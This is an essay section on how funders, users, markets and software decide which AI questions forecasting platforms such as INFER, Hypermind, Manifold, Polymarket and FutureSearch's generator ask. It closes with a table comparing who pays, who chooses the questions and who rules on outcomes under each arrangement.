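RAND, a policy research organisation, took over INFER in 2024, and the platform became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. It described Open Philanthropy's contribution as seed funding (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). The site's main AI topic was which countries would lead in research, microelectronics, software and skilled workers. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) includes a project, meant to support American leadership in AI, on whether China could make advanced chip-printing machines. The platform also collected forecasts about China's AI technology for an unnamed government body.

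Metaculus's most popular AI questions are about the arrival of general AI and the chance of catastrophe, whereas INFER and its successor asked about competition between countries. Open Philanthropy gave money to both platforms but left the choice of INFER's questions to officials, which suggests it wasn't trying to fill INFER with questions about extinction. A sponsor's worries therefore don't determine what a platform asks if the sponsor lets someone else choose the questions.

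INFER's funder, Open Philanthropy, still had some influence, however. It decided that officials should choose the questions, and it had a good idea from Foretell's record of what they would ask. Page and colleagues had also thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who handled Open Philanthropy's contract with the forecasting company Hypermind, for his input. A foundation that wants governments to take AI seriously might value questions about competition too, because they draw officials' attention to AI without mentioning catastrophe.

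The RAND platform has since closed, but RAND Forecasting Initiative doesn't explain why. The programme published 409 questions over seven seasons, and its archive preserves the 298 that were scored.

### Crowds for hire

Hypermind sells access to its forecasters, so its clients expect to choose the subject. Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* lists a March 2021 contract under which Open Philanthropy paid Hypermind $121,124 to run AI questions alongside Metaculus. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* lists another contract from the same month, worth $147,180, for forecasts on AI development. The two contracts total $268,304, more than two and a half times Metaculus's $100,000 contract for AI forecasts.

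Running the same questions on both platforms helps compare the two crowds, but it can't reveal a slanted choice of questions. If a sponsor's list has too many questions about computer chips and too few about hospitals, both crowds will answer the same unbalanced list.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt used Hypermind to commission forecasts on four tests of AI. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he describes two as the most notable, MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. When he checked the first forecasts a year later, AI had scored far higher than the crowd had thought likely. Open Philanthropy also paid for this work, but Steinhardt guessed that its money mainly led him to use Hypermind instead of Good Judgment. If he's right, the money had less effect on which questions he asked.

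Good Judgment Inc began in 2015 as a commercial offshoot of the IARPA-funded project. It sells training and custom forecasts, and its free site, Good Judgment Open, covers world affairs, finance, American politics, entertainment and sport. The free site's questions are public, but they don't show what paying clients want to know.

Investors also commission forecasts, as Bridgewater did with its Metaculus contest. No AI company appears to have openly commissioned a public set of questions about AI. OpenAI and Anthropic donated credits to people building bots for Metaculus's tournament, but Metaculus didn't mention giving either company any say over the questions. An AI company that commissioned questions about AI would have a commercial interest in the answers, because a forecast of rapid progress could help it raise money.

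### Questions from any user

On Manifold, any user can publish a question without a sponsor or a moderator's approval. Arb's *Long list of AI questions* calls this approach "anything goes." The person who writes a question usually also decides how it resolves.

Manifold's users can add their own questions, which makes it hard for a sponsor to keep a subject off the site. Someone who thinks Manifold asks too much about AI catastrophe can add a hundred questions about AI in medicine, and a group worried about catastrophe can add just as many about that, so the list will favour whoever has the most time and enthusiasm. Users also need to attract traders to their questions, which is much easier for a well-known writer than for a stranger.

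Manifold's funders came from much the same circles as Metaculus's. Its early money came from a grant programme run through Scott Alexander's blog. It later received $1.5 million from the FTX Future Fund and more than $340,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropy that supports work on AI risk. These sponsors could increase the number of AI questions without choosing any, because they were funding a site whose users were already interested in the subject.

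### Questions that attract traders

Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets where people bet real money. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes how such markets went from an obscure hobby to a multibillion-dollar industry within a year. They can operate without philanthropic sponsors but need questions that people want to bet on.

The effect is visible in the questions that FRI collected in 2024 for ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the counts used in the table.

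| Subject | Metaculus (722 questions) | Manifold (372) | Polymarket (914) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 24% | 18% | 2% |
| Politics and government | 18% | 4% | 21% |
| Security and defence | 15% | 2% | 1% |
| Economics and business | 8% | 3% | 17% |
| Sport | 2% | 17% | 51% |
| Everything else | 33% | 55% | 8% |

These figures cover only the questions FRI selected for its own purposes, and science and technology is a broader category than AI. They still suggest that a market without philanthropic sponsors would be a poor standard of balance. Nearly nine in ten of Polymarket's questions were about sport, politics or business, so almost any platform would seem to focus too much on AI by comparison.

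Commercial AI questions tend to have quick, clear answers. In 2025, for example, both sites let people bet on which company would have the top-ranked AI model on a public leaderboard at the end of the month. Traders get a regular contest between familiar companies, and the winners soon get their money.

Long-range questions are much less attractive. Suppose a market gives a 10% chance that some AI disaster will happen by 2040, but a trader thinks the true chance is 5%. She can pay 90 cents for a "no" share that she expects to be worth 95 cents. That is a gain of 5.6% over 14 years, or about 0.4% a year. Unless the market pays interest on her money, she'd do better with a savings account, so the price could stay at 10% even if most traders agreed with her.

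Alexander explains that these markets also neglect conditional questions, which ask what will happen if another event happens first, because the company has to refund everyone if the condition isn't met and such questions attract fewer customers than sports betting. A government choosing between two AI safety laws might badly want to know the likely effects of each, but that wouldn't make the question popular with traders.

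US law also restricts the choice. The federal regulator can prohibit contracts involving terrorism, assassination or war, so a company might be unable to offer a market on an AI-assisted attack even if demand were high.

Platforms that use real money don't always resolve questions reliably either. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions wrongly or controversially. In 2025, disputes over its resolutions could go to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, some of whom might have had bets on the outcome.

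### Questions written by software

Software can now write questions without a person choosing each one. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the AI forecasting company FutureSearch that produced 1,499 questions in autumn 2025.

The system begins with seeds, pieces of text that suggest a subject. FutureSearch supplied 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies. A language model searched the web and used these seeds to draft 14,073 questions, and then the system added precise resolution criteria. Further checks removed duplicates and questions that were vague, hard to resolve or too easy, leaving about one draft in nine.

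The finished questions were at least as clear as human-written ones. After an expert checked 100 of the finished questions, Bosse and colleagues estimated that about 4% would need to be annulled, compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

Bosse and colleagues sorted the questions into twelve groups. The largest was regulation and policy, with 22.5% of the questions, and others covered court cases, the Gaza war, hurricanes and commercial space launches. No group was specifically about AI, although a few AI questions may have ended up under regulation or markets. FutureSearch hadn't filtered the news by topic, but Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that starting from news favours current affairs over science and technology. Coefficient Giving, which paid for the work, would probably think too few of the questions are about AI, even though nobody had tried to exclude the subject.

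Whoever supplies the seeds can easily change the mix of topics without writing or editing any questions. FutureSearch's system produced about 0.6 finished questions per seed. If a sponsor replaced the 500 company seeds with 500 reports on AI accidents, and questions from these passed the checks equally often, the system would produce about 300 questions inspired by AI accidents, or a fifth of the list.

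The instructions to the software, known as the prompt, can also exclude whole subjects. In its first prompt, which begins "I am an admin at Metaculus", FutureSearch asks for questions that will resolve by the end of 2025 and have a probability between 5% and 95%. In another, it asks for questions that a person could check in about ten minutes. Together these rules exclude general AI in 2030, extinction by 2100 and most slow changes in how people work, without mentioning them. In the second prompt, FutureSearch also tells the software to change numerical thresholds if this makes the outcome more uncertain, so the final question may be about a different event from the draft.

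Automation hasn't replaced all the people involved either. One of the system's creators is Lawrence Phillips, who became Metaculus's AI Forecasting Lead in 2022. AI companies' products now help resolve questions too. Three copies of Google's Gemini resolved FutureSearch's questions, and Anthropic's Claude gave another answer if theirs differed. If the same system generated a question about whether Google or Anthropic would release the better model, the two companies' products would be used to resolve a question about their own makers.

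### Forecasts on demand

AI forecasters let people bypass the platforms. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's professionals led the best bots by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson found that this lead had almost disappeared by summer 2026.

Alexander tried FutureSearch's forecaster by asking whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It gave a 7% chance within five minutes, for $8. Preseen's rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave between 5% and 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question. FutureSearch's system also suggested asking about a smaller reduction by an earlier date, so software can influence which question people ask next.

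A sponsor can now get a probability for questions that Metaculus would reject, such as Arb's entry on what $5 million of lobbying for a European AI law would achieve. Alexander says several companies already offer conditional forecasts, although the experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at making them. If nobody can ever check the answer, the sponsor also has no score for judging whether the forecast deserved trust.

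These systems are worse at forecasting the progress of AI itself. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, by the end of the year. That estimate soon proved far too low.

Cheap forecasts also make it easier for a sponsor to pick the question that gets the answer it wants. On Metaculus, a sponsor has to settle the wording before people forecast. With an AI forecaster, it can try twenty wordings for $160 and publish only the most alarming result. Suppose the answers average 10%, with a standard deviation of three percentage points between wordings. If they follow a bell curve, the highest of the twenty will be almost 16% on average. The sponsor can get this result without altering any of the forecasts. Critics can try other wordings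 for $8 each, but unless the sponsor publishes everything it asked, they won't know how many results it left out.

### Who chooses under each arrangement?

None of these arrangements removes the influence of whoever chooses the questions, but they put different people in that position.

| Platform | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Is the sponsor visible? | Who rules on outcomes | AI questions |
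|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Philanthropies and clients | Users, staff and clients | Often for commissions, but not for platform support | Administrators | General AI, catastrophe, chips and laws |
| Good Judgment Project | IARPA | IARPA and researchers | Yes | Tournament organisers | Not one of the main themes |
| SciCast | IARPA | Researchers and scientists | Yes | Researchers and scientists | No known count |
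| Foretell | CSET | CSET staff | Yes | CSET staff | Defence contracts, jobs and visas |
| INFER, later RAND | Open Philanthropy, later RAND | US officials and RAND researchers | Funder named, but not every client | Programme staff | Competition between countries |
| Hypermind | Clients | Mainly clients | Sometimes | Platform staff | Benchmarks, hardware, research and economic effects |
| Manifold | Philanthropies, at least early on | Any user | Site's funders, but not necessarily an author's | Usually the author | Anything from films to chess |
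| Kalshi and Polymarket | Traders and investors | The companies, guided by demand and the law | Questions rarely have one | Kalshi itself, or a vote in Polymarket disputes | Quick contests between AI companies |
| FutureSearch's question writer | Coefficient Giving | Software, using its makers' seeds and prompts | Yes | Language models | Too few for a separate group |
| AI forecasters on demand | The user | The user | Only if the user discloses it | Often nobody | Whatever the user asks |

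INFER did the most to separate funding from question selection, which is probably the best protection against a sponsor with strong views about AI. But the officials who chose its questions also had views, and its main AI topic included little about AI's effects on schools or hospitals. Manifold gives people interested in those effects the best chance to add the missing questions, though not the best chance to get them forecast.

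FutureSearch's method is the easiest to inspect. The company published its prompts and described its sources, so a critic could run a similar system with different seeds and compare the two lists of questions. On Metaculus and Polymarket, critics can study only the questions that appeared, because neither platform seems to publish a full list of the ideas it turned down.
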